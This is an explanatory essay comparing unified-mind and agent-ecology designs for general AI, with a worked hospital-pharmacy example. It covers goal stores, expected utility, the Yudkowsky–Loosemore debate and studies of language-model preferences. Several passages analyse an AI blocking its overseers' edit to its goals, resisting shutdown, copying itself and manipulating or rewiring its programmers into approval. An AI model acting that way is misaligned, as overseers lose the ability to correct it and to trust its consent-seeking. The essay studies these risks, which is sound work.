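# Agent ecologies and unified minds: where goals, alignment and control sit in a general AI

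## Two ways to build a general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence means a machine that could do most kinds of intellectual work, whereas a chess program can do only one. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to organise such a machine. In a unified mind, one decision process draws on shared memory and directs all action. In an agent ecology, behaviour arises from many interacting parts, with no central record of the system's purpose. Both ideas started as theories of the human mind, decades before language models (networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). People now apply both to systems that run on language models.

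The choice matters most when something goes wrong, such as when a competent general AI pursues the wrong goal. If the AI acts on a written statement of its purpose, one could start by reading and correcting that statement. If it has no such statement, one has to work out which parts, or which links between parts, produce the unwanted result, and there may be no single cause. This contrast is somewhat too simple, as the history of the two ideas suggests.

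### Minsky's society and Newell's single mind

Marvin Minsky set out the ecological idea in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the *Prologue* he proposes to build a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself", which he calls agents. The proposal grew out of difficulties with a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built in the late 1960s (Singh, 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind*). The robot had a camera and a hand, and it had to copy structures of children's blocks. No single method was enough. Vision alone rarely gave the robot an object's shape, so the programs also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. By 1977, in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky had turned this lesson into a theory that the mind is an organised society of communicating agents, each very simple.

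Minsky returns to blocks in the book's section *The World of Blocks*, where an agent called Builder makes towers by calling on other agents. One of these, Add, in turn calls on agents that find a block and put it in place. Minsky requires that no agent be intelligent itself. The theorist must replace any agent that would have to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones, because otherwise the theory assumes the intelligence it is meant to explain. No single agent contains the knowledge of how to build a tower, so Minsky looks for it in how the agents connect. He uses the word "agency" for Builder seen from the outside, where it appears to know its job, and "agent" for Builder seen from the inside, where it is a few switches that turn each other on and off. His example is a steering wheel, which a driver treats as a thing that changes the car's direction, while someone repairing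 the steering must treat it as one part connected to a shaft, gear and rod.

Allen Newell took the opposite approach. In 1962 he wrote that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net", which Singh presents as the conventional view that Minsky and Papert came to reject. Newell's mature statement is the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), where he writes, "It is one mind that minds them all". Gunzelmann's symposium paper of the same name quotes the passage at length. Newell accepted that minds have parts, but held that the parts work together to produce behaviour and that a theory has to explain how. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) makes the case by example, applying one computer system, Soar, to tasks as different as typing, logic puzzles and understanding sentences. Newell offers Soar as one of several candidates that the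 field should try.

Soar is an architecture, which *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird) defines as the fixed structure within which thinking takes place. Its working memory contains the system's current goals, perceptions and inferences so far. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) again uses a tower of blocks to explain how Soar works. Rules that match the contents of working memory fire in parallel. One rule proposes moving a clear block off the block beneath it, and fires once for each such block. Another rule may reject any proposal that would move a block already in the tower. When no further rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the resulting preferences to select one action, which further rules carry out. If the preferences conflict or are not enough to select an action, Soar sets up a subproblem and runs the same cycle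 on it.

Neither tower builder is a pure case, although one has its goal in working memory and no part of the other contains a goal. Laird notes that Soar has no predefined structure for goals, and that programmers often put knowledge of the task into the rules that propose actions. The rule against moving a tower block protects the tower, and someone who read only the goal would not find that protection. Minsky's theory has a place for explicit goals. His section *Difference-Engines* describes a machine that contains a description of a desired situation. Its sub-agents respond to differences between that description and the actual situation, and each acts to reduce the difference that triggered it. He took the design from the General Problem Solver, which Newell himself had developed with J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon in the late 1950s. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines a goal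 as the description inside such a machine, and adds that a person's many agencies may have different goals without the person being aware of them. Minsky's society can therefore contain many explicit goals without having one for the whole.

Neither programme has shown that its design is the right one for a general intelligence. Singh found in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, partly because the book presents it in fragments. Twenty-five years after Newell's book, Gunzelmann judged that existing architectures fell well short of Newell's aim and that perception, language and emotion remained poorly understood.

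### Agents, goals, alignment and control

Minsky's word "agent" needs a broader definition because researchers now use it for much more capable things. An agent is a system that selects actions in response to its situation. A thermostat that starts the boiler when the room falls below 19 degrees is an agent, and so is a language model that can search the web and send email. A sub-agent is an agent that is a working part of a larger system, like the thermostat in an office block's heating system.

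A goal store is a component that holds a system's goals for its planner to consult when choosing actions. A simple example is the destination field of a car's navigation system. The destination is a declared goal, meaning one that the system can read, reason about and change. If the road to the address is closed, the software can compare nearby car parks and make one of them the destination instead. The belief–desire–intention architecture, a design from the 1990s, is more elaborate. It keeps separate records of what a program takes to be true, what it is to achieve and what it has committed to doing. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends this architecture, along with related formal models, for its "explicit, inspectable representations of mental states".

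An implicit goal is an outcome that a system reliably brings about although no component represents it. For example, a cheap robot vacuum cleaner might drive straight until it bumps into something, then turn by a random angle. It will cover most of the floor in an hour, although nothing in it represents the floor or cleanliness.

Alignment is the match between what a system tends to bring about and what the people responsible for it intend. Control is people's ability to inspect, redirect, limit or stop a system. An autopilot that holds the course its crew intend is aligned in that respect, and the crew have control if they can disconnect it. Either can easily exist without the other. A crew may be able to disconnect an autopilot that steers badly, or may have no way to disconnect one that steers well.

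### One process or many, declared or implicit

How many decision processes a system has is a separate question from whether any component contains an explicit goal for the whole system. The simple contrast between a "unified mind with a written goal" and an "agent ecology without one" combines the two questions, but the standard definitions in the field do not. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes a multi-agent system as a collection of autonomous agents that interact in a common environment, possibly cooperating or competing. A system can meet that description whether or not one of its agents holds the overall objective. The two questions therefore give four possible combinations.

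| | A component states the goal of the whole | No component states it |
|---|---|---|
| **One decision process** | A classical planner | An end-to-end trained network |
| **Many decision processes** | An orchestrator directing language-model workers | A market of simple agents |

A classical planner, such as the General Problem Solver, compares its description of the desired situation with the present one and searches for actions that close the gap. An end-to-end trained network has no separate planner or goal store, because training adjusts the whole path from input to output together. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the single-model case as *y* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input, *y* the answer and θ the learned numbers inside the network. No term in that formula stands for a goal. Training might still produce something inside θ that works like a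 goal store, but only evidence about particular networks can show whether it has, so the table sorts systems by what their designers put in. In a market, each trader follows a rule about its own gains, and goods may reach the places that are short of them even though no trader aims for this. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a two-agent version, in which a management agent sets requirements that a programmer agent has to implement.

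The line between one process and many is harder to draw for language models than for thermostats. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* formally defines a group as *N* agents, each of which may be the same base model (the trained network that one or many agents run on) with a different prompt that assigns it a role. A rule determines which agent speaks at each step and what context it receives, and a final function turns the transcript into an answer. A team of ten agents may therefore be one network that a program calls ten times. By the definition above, whether the team is one mind depends on memory and decision, not on the number of networks. Ten calls that each receive a separate part of the task are ten decision processes, but if every call receives the full transcript, the arrangement looks much more like one process with a shared memory.

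The distinction also blurs from the other side, because a single model's reasoning can resemble a group discussion. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that when models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, the chain resembles a debate between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. In its controlled experiments, base models rewarded only for accurate reasoning became more conversational, and they improved faster if they had first trained on conversations rather than monologues. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) cites this work as evidence that robust reasoning is a social process even within a single mind. The experiments are good evidence that dialogue helps such models reason, but weaker evidence that the models contain several agents, since a single network writes the whole debate in one shared context.

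Recent papers cite Minsky as a forerunner, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026) traces today's language agents to both traditions, Soar and the society of simple agents. But the connection to Minsky is looser than it looks. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) says that language models have revived his vision because the agents are now "genuine reasoners rather than rule-following automata", but Minsky required agents to be too simple to reason. As Singh points out, they were also too simple to understand the languages of most other agents, whereas language-model workers send each other instructions in English. Arguments about mindless parts therefore do not automatically apply to a team of language models, any of which could hold a declared goal of its own.

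### A hospital pharmacy

Suppose a system orders drugs for a hospital, and the managers tell it to cut drug spending without letting any drug run out. The hospital uses 20 vials of one antibiotic a day and has 140 left. The usual supplier delivers in five days. A new supplier offers the same antibiotic for less but delivers in nine days.

Built as a unified mind, the system has a goal store with two lines. The first is to minimise the total of price times quantity over all purchases. The second is that stock(*d*, *t*) must be greater than zero for every drug *d* at every time *t*. A single planner uses both lines, along with a shared memory of stocks, prices, delivery times and expected use. It calculates that 140 vials will last seven days and that an order from the new supplier would leave two days with none, which would violate the second line, so it orders from the usual supplier. The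 words "without letting any drug run out" are represented by the second line, which a pharmacist could change to require a week's reserve instead of a bare minimum.

The same system could be built as an agent ecology. Each drug has a sub-agent that places an order when stock falls to a fixed level. For the antibiotic the level is 140 vials, which someone once calculated as five days' use plus 40 to spare. A buying agent sends every order to the cheapest approved supplier. Other agents look for cheaper equivalents, or lower the reorder level of drugs that sit too long on the shelf. For years no drug runs out, so the system has that outcome as an implicit goal, but the goal isn't written anywhere in it. The closest thing to it is the reorder level of 140, which prevents a shortage only if deliveries take no more than seven days. When the new supplier appears, the buying agent switches to it,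 and the hospital goes without the antibiotic for two days even though every agent has followed its rule. The pharmacist could raise the reorder level above 180, bar slow suppliers, or make the buying agent check the stock before it chooses a supplier, and would have to work out how each change affects spending.

The unified version seems to do better here, though partly because of how the story is told. Suppose its shared memory wrongly lists the new supplier's delivery time as five days. The planner then places the cheap order, and the antibiotic runs out on the same day as before. The stored goal is correct, so rewriting it would be the wrong repair. The second line also relies on another component to decide what counts as stock, including whether a vial that expires tonight counts.

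The remaining two designs put the clause about shortages in other places. With an end-to-end trained network, the engineers might have subtracted a penalty for every shortage when they scored its performance in training. Whatever survives of the clause is somewhere in the learned numbers. With an orchestrator, the whole sentence is in its instructions. Yet the orchestrator may give a worker only the task of finding a cheaper source of the antibiotic, and the worker, with no instruction about shortages, returns the nine-day supplier. If the orchestrator accepts the answer without checking the delivery time, the antibiotic runs out, and a pharmacist who looks for the mistake in the orchestrator's instructions will find the clause intact.

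## Unified minds that store their goals as statements

### One decision cycle

The planner in the unified pharmacy repeats a cycle whenever stock, prices or deliveries change. It reads the goal store, where the two goals are to keep spending low and to keep the stock of every drug above zero. Neither goal mentions antibiotics, so the planner has to work out what the goals require today. The antibiotic in stock will last seven days, so getting a delivery by then becomes a subgoal. The planner lists orders that might achieve it, predicts the result of each, selects one and places it. When the vials arrive or fail to arrive, it updates its records of stock and of that supplier's delivery time. The subgoal then lapses, but the two goals in the store stay the same.

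Newell's Soar sets up a subgoal whenever its rules cannot settle on one action. It then saves the answer as a new rule, which its designers call chunking. The next time the same situation comes up, Soar applies that rule directly and needs no subgoal. Someone who inspects a well-practised Soar program will therefore find less explicit reasoning than in an unpractised one, because the results of old subgoals have become something like habits.

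ACT-R, a model of human thought by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, has a goal buffer, a slot for the current goal. On each cycle, ACT-R compares its rules with the contents of this buffer and a few others, such as those for vision and memory, and fires one rule. Early versions also had a stack that kept interrupted goals in perfect order. Later versions have no stack, so a model that leaves a task has to recall the old goal from ordinary memory, and may fail to, as people do. Storing a goal as a statement therefore makes it easy to read while it is in the buffer, but doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

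Choosing an action is harder when predictions are uncertain. Suppose the usual supplier is late one time in twenty and then takes nine days instead of five. No order now guarantees that stock stays above zero, and a line that simply forbids shortages gives the planner no way to weigh a small risk of one against a saving. The standard remedy is to give every outcome a score, called its utility, and to weight each score by the outcome's probability:

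EU(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible outcome, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and U(*s*) is the outcome's utility. EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility, and the planner takes the action for which it is highest. (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it did this.)

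To use the formula, the managers have to put a price on a day without the antibiotic. Say they choose £5,000. The utility of an outcome is then minus the money spent, minus £5,000 for each day without stock. An order of 200 vials costs £2,000 from the usual supplier and £1,600 from the new one, which takes nine days in nine cases out of ten and seven days in the tenth. A nine-day delivery means two days without the drug, so the sums are:

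EU(usual supplier) = −2,000 − 5,000 × (0.05 × 2) = −2,500

EU(new supplier) = −1,600 − 5,000 × (0.9 × 2) = −10,600

The planner pays the extra £400. It would stop doing so if the price of a shortage day fell below about £235, which is the extra £400 divided by the 1.7 days of shortage it prevents. The managers' original instruction didn't include a price, so somebody had to supply one, and a price of £200 would lead the planner to a different decision than a price of £5,000.

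### Supergoals and subgoals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out a book-length design for an AI that would reliably benefit people, built around a distinction between supergoals and subgoals. The system values supergoals for their own sake, and values subgoals only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal, perhaps through several steps. A subgoal's value therefore changes when the prediction changes.

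In Yudkowsky's worked example, an event inherits value from the action it may lead to. Taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A inherits 83 per cent of that difference, or 12.29. When Yudkowsky lowers the value of one of the goals that A serves, the difference for A falls to 10.06 and the event's value to 8.35, without anyone editing either number. In principle the system could do without subgoals and score every action directly by its effect on the supergoals, as the expected-utility formula does. Subgoals save computing time, as counting pieces does for a chess program that cannot follow every game to the end.

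Yudkowsky contrasts this with a design in which value spreads by association. If such a system liked loud noises and often saw lightning with thunder, it would come to like flashes of light. It might then flash its monitor on and off indefinitely, even though this never made a noise. A system that passes value only along predictions would try flashing the monitor, hear nothing and stop.

He also describes a traffic-control AI on a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. An AI with the supergoal of reducing accidents can treat the dispute as a factual question and send cars to whichever side turns out to be safer. If a Dexter programmer had made "drive on the right" the supergoal, no accident statistics could have changed the AI's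 choice.

The same thing can happen with a more ordinary aim. Suppose the city asks its traffic AI for less congestion, which people want so that they can get to work on time and ambulances can get through. The AI finds that it can empty the centre by closing half the roads into it, which would add 40 minutes to most journeys. It will see little value in this plan if "less congestion" is a subgoal of "people reach their destinations quickly and safely", because clearing the streets this way wouldn't make journeys quicker, but it will rate the plan as excellent if "less congestion" is the supergoal. The two systems might behave identically for years, as long as clear streets and quick journeys went together.

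Yudkowsky thinks programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for an AI, and he notes that people worried about controlling AIs often propose this. An unconditional rule omits the reasons that would tell the system when to make an exception, but he thinks people are drawn to such rules because having no loopholes makes them look safer. In his extreme example, an AI whose only supergoal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computers to do it, even though the people who wanted the proof also wanted to live to read it.

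His own design has a single supergoal, which he calls Friendliness, and derives everything else from it, including the AI's efforts to improve itself. This removes conflicts between separate final goals, but an error in the supergoal affects everything the system does.

### Reading, editing and verifying

A goal store lets people read and correct the system's purpose and check its plans against a definite statement. Yudkowsky also argues that engineers can always rewrite a unified goal system as a set of independent drives, but he expects the reverse to be much harder, because the drives no longer contain the reasons that connected them. He therefore recommends that even commercial AI projects with modest aims store their systems' goals as statements.

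How much a reader learns from a goal statement depends on how the system interprets it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until events match its user's specification. As a safeguard, the machine has a regret button, and the specification gives a huge negative score to any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, so the outcome scores well. The user could have read the specification beforehand and found nothing wrong with it.

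An inspector learns even less from reading a goal when a word in it refers to something the system has learned. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), a paper that attacks such scenarios, quotes a later example of Yudkowsky's. Programmers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and an AI uses it to decide what counts as happiness. A powerful enough AI might then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, because the network puts them in the same category as real ones. An inspector who opened the goal store would find a statement about smiling people, but the AI would be using a boundary the network had learned between two sets of photographs. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about his 2001 diagrams, that a box labelled with a goal's name may stand for a whole complex of memories and experiences.

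Editing has a different weakness. Suppose the pharmacy's managers decide to lower the price of a shortage day from £5,000 to £200. With the new figure, the cheap supplier scores −1,960 and the usual one −2,020, so the planner would switch to the cheap one. But a planner evaluating the edit beforehand has to use the current figure, by which the switch takes it from −2,500 to −10,600, a loss of £8,100 on every such order. If the planner can foresee the edit and prevent it at a cost below £8,100, the expected-utility formula selects prevention, even if the planner has no instinct for self-preservation.

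An ordinary ordering program could not do this, because its model of the world covers vials and suppliers but not its own settings. A general AI's model would presumably include itself and the people who might edit it. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in a passage that Loosemore quotes, predicts that without special precautions such a system will resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources at other people's expense. Nobody needs to program these behaviours in, and Omohundro attributes them to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

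Yudkowsky had reached a related conclusion seven years earlier. Some subgoals are convergent, meaning they help with many different supergoals, and protecting the current supergoal is one of them. He did not think an AI would inevitably pursue such subgoals, because they have value only if they serve that AI's supergoal. For example, an AI whose supergoal includes shutting itself down has no reason to survive, and an AI with a goal it can complete once and for all has no reason to go on afterwards.

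His remedy is to have the AI treat its stated supergoal as an estimate of something outside itself. What the programmers say then counts as evidence about the true goal. He illustrates the arithmetic with a simpler question, whether curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI starts out thinking this only 10 per cent likely. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, a programmer says that curiosity leads to discoveries in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false. Hearing the statement therefore raises the AI's confidence to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9 per cent. The increase is this large mostly because the AI expects its programmers to assert something false very rarely.

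In the pharmacy, the planner would hold £5,000 as its best estimate of what a shortage day costs the hospital. The managers' correction would then help it correct a figure it was already trying to get right, and blocking the edit would discard useful information. But Yudkowsky points out that this stops working once an AI can predict everything its programmers might say, because it then learns nothing new when they say it. He wanted a further layer, in which the AI could ask whether its goals had sound causes and whether the structure of its goal system was mistaken. He described this layer at length but had no working system to show that it could be built.

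Verification works best for the part of the system that is easiest to get right. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple planner always takes the action with the highest score. The proof does not cover the predictions that go into the score, such as the wrong delivery time that emptied the pharmacy's shelves in the unified version. It also does not show that the planner looked far enough ahead. An AI might know that heavy objects fall and that people are easily hurt, and still drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window if it spent no computing time on the consequences. Yudkowsky suggests using tests that take little computation, such as measuring how much matter an action affects, to decide which actions to examine further. But he recognizes that a million small decisions, each clearing one block of memory, could wipe out something important without any of them being large enough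 to trigger the test. A unified mind can therefore produce an outcome that it never considered as a whole, which looks much like the problem with an ecology.

Saved subgoals also cause trouble. If a planner keeps an old reorder level to save computing time, it can go out of date when deliveries slow down, like the fixed level of 140 vials in the pharmacy ecology. Yudkowsky proposes rechecking the whole path from action to supergoal before any major action, but the ecology has no such path.

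### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks the frightening AI scenarios result from one particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its basic symbols each stand for something definite in the world and have no hidden internal mechanisms. The system uses logical rules to combine these symbols into statements with degrees of truth. Its goals are statements of the same kind. It breaks them down into subgoals and chooses actions by expected utility. Loosemore traces this way of managing goals back to Newell and Simon's work on problem solving.

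His main example is an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. The argument against it is roughly as follows.

1. In the scenarios, a superintelligent AI pursues its goal in a way that the people who set the goal plainly reject.
2. The writers who take these scenarios seriously assume that the AI is a Canonical Logical AI.
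3. Such an AI would carry on despite the protests only if it could not consider that its own reasoning had gone wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
5. No coherent intelligence could tolerate a contradiction between this knowledge and its own behaviour.
6. The AI would therefore either fail at an early stage or redesign itself to remove the contradiction.

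The claim about fallibility is well supported. Loosemore points out that abstract terms have unclear boundaries, probabilities contain errors, engineers may change the reasoning engine with unexpected effects, and limited computing time forces the system to cut its searches short. A superintelligence would surely know this about itself. If its programmers told it that the drip resulted from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them.

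*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a direct reply to the paper, accepts that the AI would believe its programmers. On its reading of Yudkowsky, the AI understands their protests and knows that they now regard the goal as a mistake. It still goes ahead with the drip because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers want.

In the expected-utility formula, a protest is evidence, which changes P(*s* | *a*), the system's view of what will happen, but not the utility U(*s*). Suppose the managers of the pharmacy have set the price of a shortage day at £200, and the pharmacists object to the cheap, slow supplier. The planner can record, correctly and with complete confidence, that every pharmacist thinks the price is wrong, but the cheap supplier still scores −1,960 and the usual one −2,020. The ranking would change only if the utility took the objection into account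 or somebody changed the price.

If this is right, the scenario does not need the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and the contradiction Loosemore finds in the AI disappears. His prediction about redesign also becomes doubtful. A system that discovered faults in its reasoning would have good reason to repair them, because the repairs would make it better at pursuing its existing goals. To replace those goals, it would need a standard by which the new ones were better, and its only standard is its present utility function. The reply applies to any system with a stable ranking of outcomes that does not change when the system learns new facts, even if the system does not use transparent symbols or formal logic.

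Loosemore's argument is stronger when he asks why the programmers would leave out what he calls checking code, which would compare the AI's motivation with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already called this an extremely good idea, but worried that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replies that an AI that has to ask before acting would also have to ask before rewiring their brains.

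Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have different checks in mind. If approval is a quantity for the AI to maximise, Yudkowsky's worry is justified, because the AI could rewire its programmers to approve of everything. If every action needs approval beforehand, Loosemore's answer works, at least against rewiring. The programmers would still have to define what counts as an action and as asking fairly. An AI that may say anything while asking could talk them into agreeing.

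Programmers would still need these definitions if they gave the AI the goal of doing what people mean. A superintelligence would understand what people mean better than the programmers do, but they have to install the goal before the superintelligence exists. If they describe "what people mean" slightly wrongly, the finished system will see the mistake and may have no reason to correct it. This objection is strongest against a hand-written utility function. It applies less clearly to a trained network that already follows ordinary instructions, and only experiments can show whether such a network contains a comparable goal at all.

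### Motivation as many weak constraints

Loosemore prefers an alternative called swarm relaxation. It has many small elements, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Weak constraints connect them, each favouring some combinations of states over others, and the elements keep adjusting until they settle into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Motivation works the same way as thought, so a decision depends on a great deal of context and no single statement determines it. He compares the design to human minds and to connectionist systems, the neural-network models that psychologists developed in the 1980s.

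In one sense, Loosemore is right that the design removes a single point of failure, as a toy version of the pharmacy shows. Suppose four constraints bear on the choice of supplier. A preference for low prices pulls towards the new supplier with a strength of 3. A preference for comfortable stocks pulls towards the usual supplier with a strength of 4, the pharmacists' objections with 3 and familiarity with 1. The usual supplier wins by 8 to 3. If a fault deletes any one of the constraints in its favour, it still wins, by 4 to 3 at worst. In the goal store, by contrast, deleting the line about shortages changes the order immediately.

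Spreading the motivation across many constraints protects only against a fault in one constraint at a time. Suppose the constraints formed over years in which every delivery took five days or less. The system has learned that 140 vials is a comfortable stock, and the pharmacists, who have never seen a shortage, do not object. Two constraints now drop out together, and the rest favor the new supplier by 3 to 1. Spreading the motivation out has not helped, because all of it came from the same experience.

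The redundancy also makes repairs harder. If the preference for comfortable stocks were itself the mistake, so that the hospital was paying too much for a drug it had plenty of, deleting that constraint would change nothing. In the toy version, a manager could delete a second constraint or raise the weight on price. In a large network whose elements have no clear meanings, no element is labelled "price", so the manager would first have to find out which elements acted together as a preference for cheap drugs.

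Loosemore offers human beings as his evidence, writing that in 2014 there were about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences and no Canonical Logical AI that came close to human ability. Human minds show that general intelligence is possible without a goal store. They are much weaker evidence of safety, since people with the same kind of mind have run both hospitals and death camps. Because no logical AI of this ability existed, the frightening predictions and the reassuring ones were equally untested. Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite lesson from human minds. He could not say whether a person's supergoals lie in stated philosophy, emotions, or pleasure and pain, and he called the arrangement a "godawful mess".

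Even Loosemore does not rely on weak constraints alone. In his account of how a badly designed logical AI would rebuild itself as a swarm, the AI moves the checking code to "as secure a place in the design" as it can. That code compares the system's motivation with what its programmers said they intended, so it needs a record of their intentions and a way to read the motivation. The record is much like a goal store, and anyone who corrupted it would corrupt the check. Reading the motivation is harder than in a logical AI, because the swarm has no list of goals to compare with the record. The check might instead have to test the system's behaviour in enough different cases to include a supplier that takes nine days.

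## Whether language models have a central place for goals

Nobody designs a language model with a central store of goals, but training may have produced one. If so, engineers could look for the stored goal and correct it, and Omohundro's worry that a goal-driven system will resist correction would apply to language models too. Researchers have searched for central goals in several ways, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they mean different things by "goal".

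### Instructions, internal activity and choices

Suppose the hospital gives its drug ordering to a language model, with the managers' sentence about cutting spending without shortages as its instructions. The model's goal could be that sentence. It could also be a pattern in the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, if that pattern stands for avoiding shortages and affects the orders. Or it could be a regularity in the model's choices, such as nearly always paying extra to prevent a shortage over a thousand orders, whatever causes this inside the model.

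Only the sentence is a declared goal. The model can read it and reason about it, and can rewrite it if it keeps its own notes or instructs another model. An internal pattern could cause the orders even if the model couldn't describe or change it. A regularity is an observer's summary of what the system does, not a component of it, so on its own it is at most evidence of an implicit goal.

A classical planner always ranks actions by its goal store, but in a language model the instruction is just part of the input *x*, and the learned numbers θ determine how it affects the output. The model has to learn to follow instructions through training, which also produces other habits that may conflict with this one. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write entries for a competition, and in some cases told them that a win would fund something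 harmful. The task was the same, but a panel of other models, which didn't know about the harmful cause, preferred those entries to ones with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time.

Even identical text can lead to different behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and its answer was different nearly every time.

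### Choices that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for central values in language models. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

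They then looked for one set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome *x* a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and predicts that a language model will prefer *x* to *y* with probability

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the gap into a probability. If the means are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84 per cent. The test is whether utilities fitted to some of the answers predict the others.

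The fit was better for larger language models, which also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Developers probably did not intend some of the rankings. For example, the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

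These are regularities in choice, and the researchers' method of measuring them makes the models look somewhat more consistent than they are. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they argue that the models use a fixed letter to express indifference. The utilities do fit better across many models after averaging. But a preference that reverses when the options swap places is also an inconsistency, and averaging removes it before the researchers test for coherence.

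The researchers looked for the utilities inside the models by training linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes a description of the outcome. The probes worked better in larger models. This result shows only a correlation, because a probe can succeed with any information from which an outcome's appeal is easy to calculate. A model that encodes how people feel about kayaks and asteroids has such information, whether or not that information affects its choices.

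Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change the preferences. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training it further on examples from a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model answered in the role of people drawn from US census data. On questions kept out of the training, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. So fine-tuning can change how a model ranks outcomes, including pairs it wasn't trained on. It did so by adjusting numbers throughout the network in response to some 10,000 questions, rather than by changing a single stored goal.

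A goal store should also affect actions other than answering questions about preferences, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and got similar results. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near either the top or the bottom of that model's own ranking.

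The promise made no reliable difference. Judges preferred the high-utility entry in 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, from 48.7 to 53.6, includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect, and larger gaps in utility didn't help. But a direct appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could tell when they did.

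A person who cared about saving a thousand lives would presumably try harder on the essay, but the models may not have treated the sponsor as real. The harmful causes did lower quality, so the promises had some influence, but a harmful phrase could trigger a trained aversion without any belief that the money would arrive. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and they cite other work in which preferences did predict a model's refusals and its advice about donations. Their experiment is evidence against a single set of utilities that a model applies in everything it does.

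*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about numerical preferences. If a model says that a person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, it should also say that £10 would compensate the person for getting the second item instead of the first. The judgments Ford and colleagues collected lack this consistency, so no single utility function fits them. But these judgments were a model's estimates of what someone else wants, so they are only indirect evidence of what the model itself prefers.

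*Utility Engineering* also tested how models rate outcomes in which their own preference between two things later reverses. Larger models rated such reversals lower, especially when they affected strong preferences. This is what one would expect from a system that judges an edit by its current utilities, like the pharmacy planner that had reason to block the managers' edit. But the models only expressed a preference about a described future, and the researchers say the result does not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

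### Narrow training that changes a model's character

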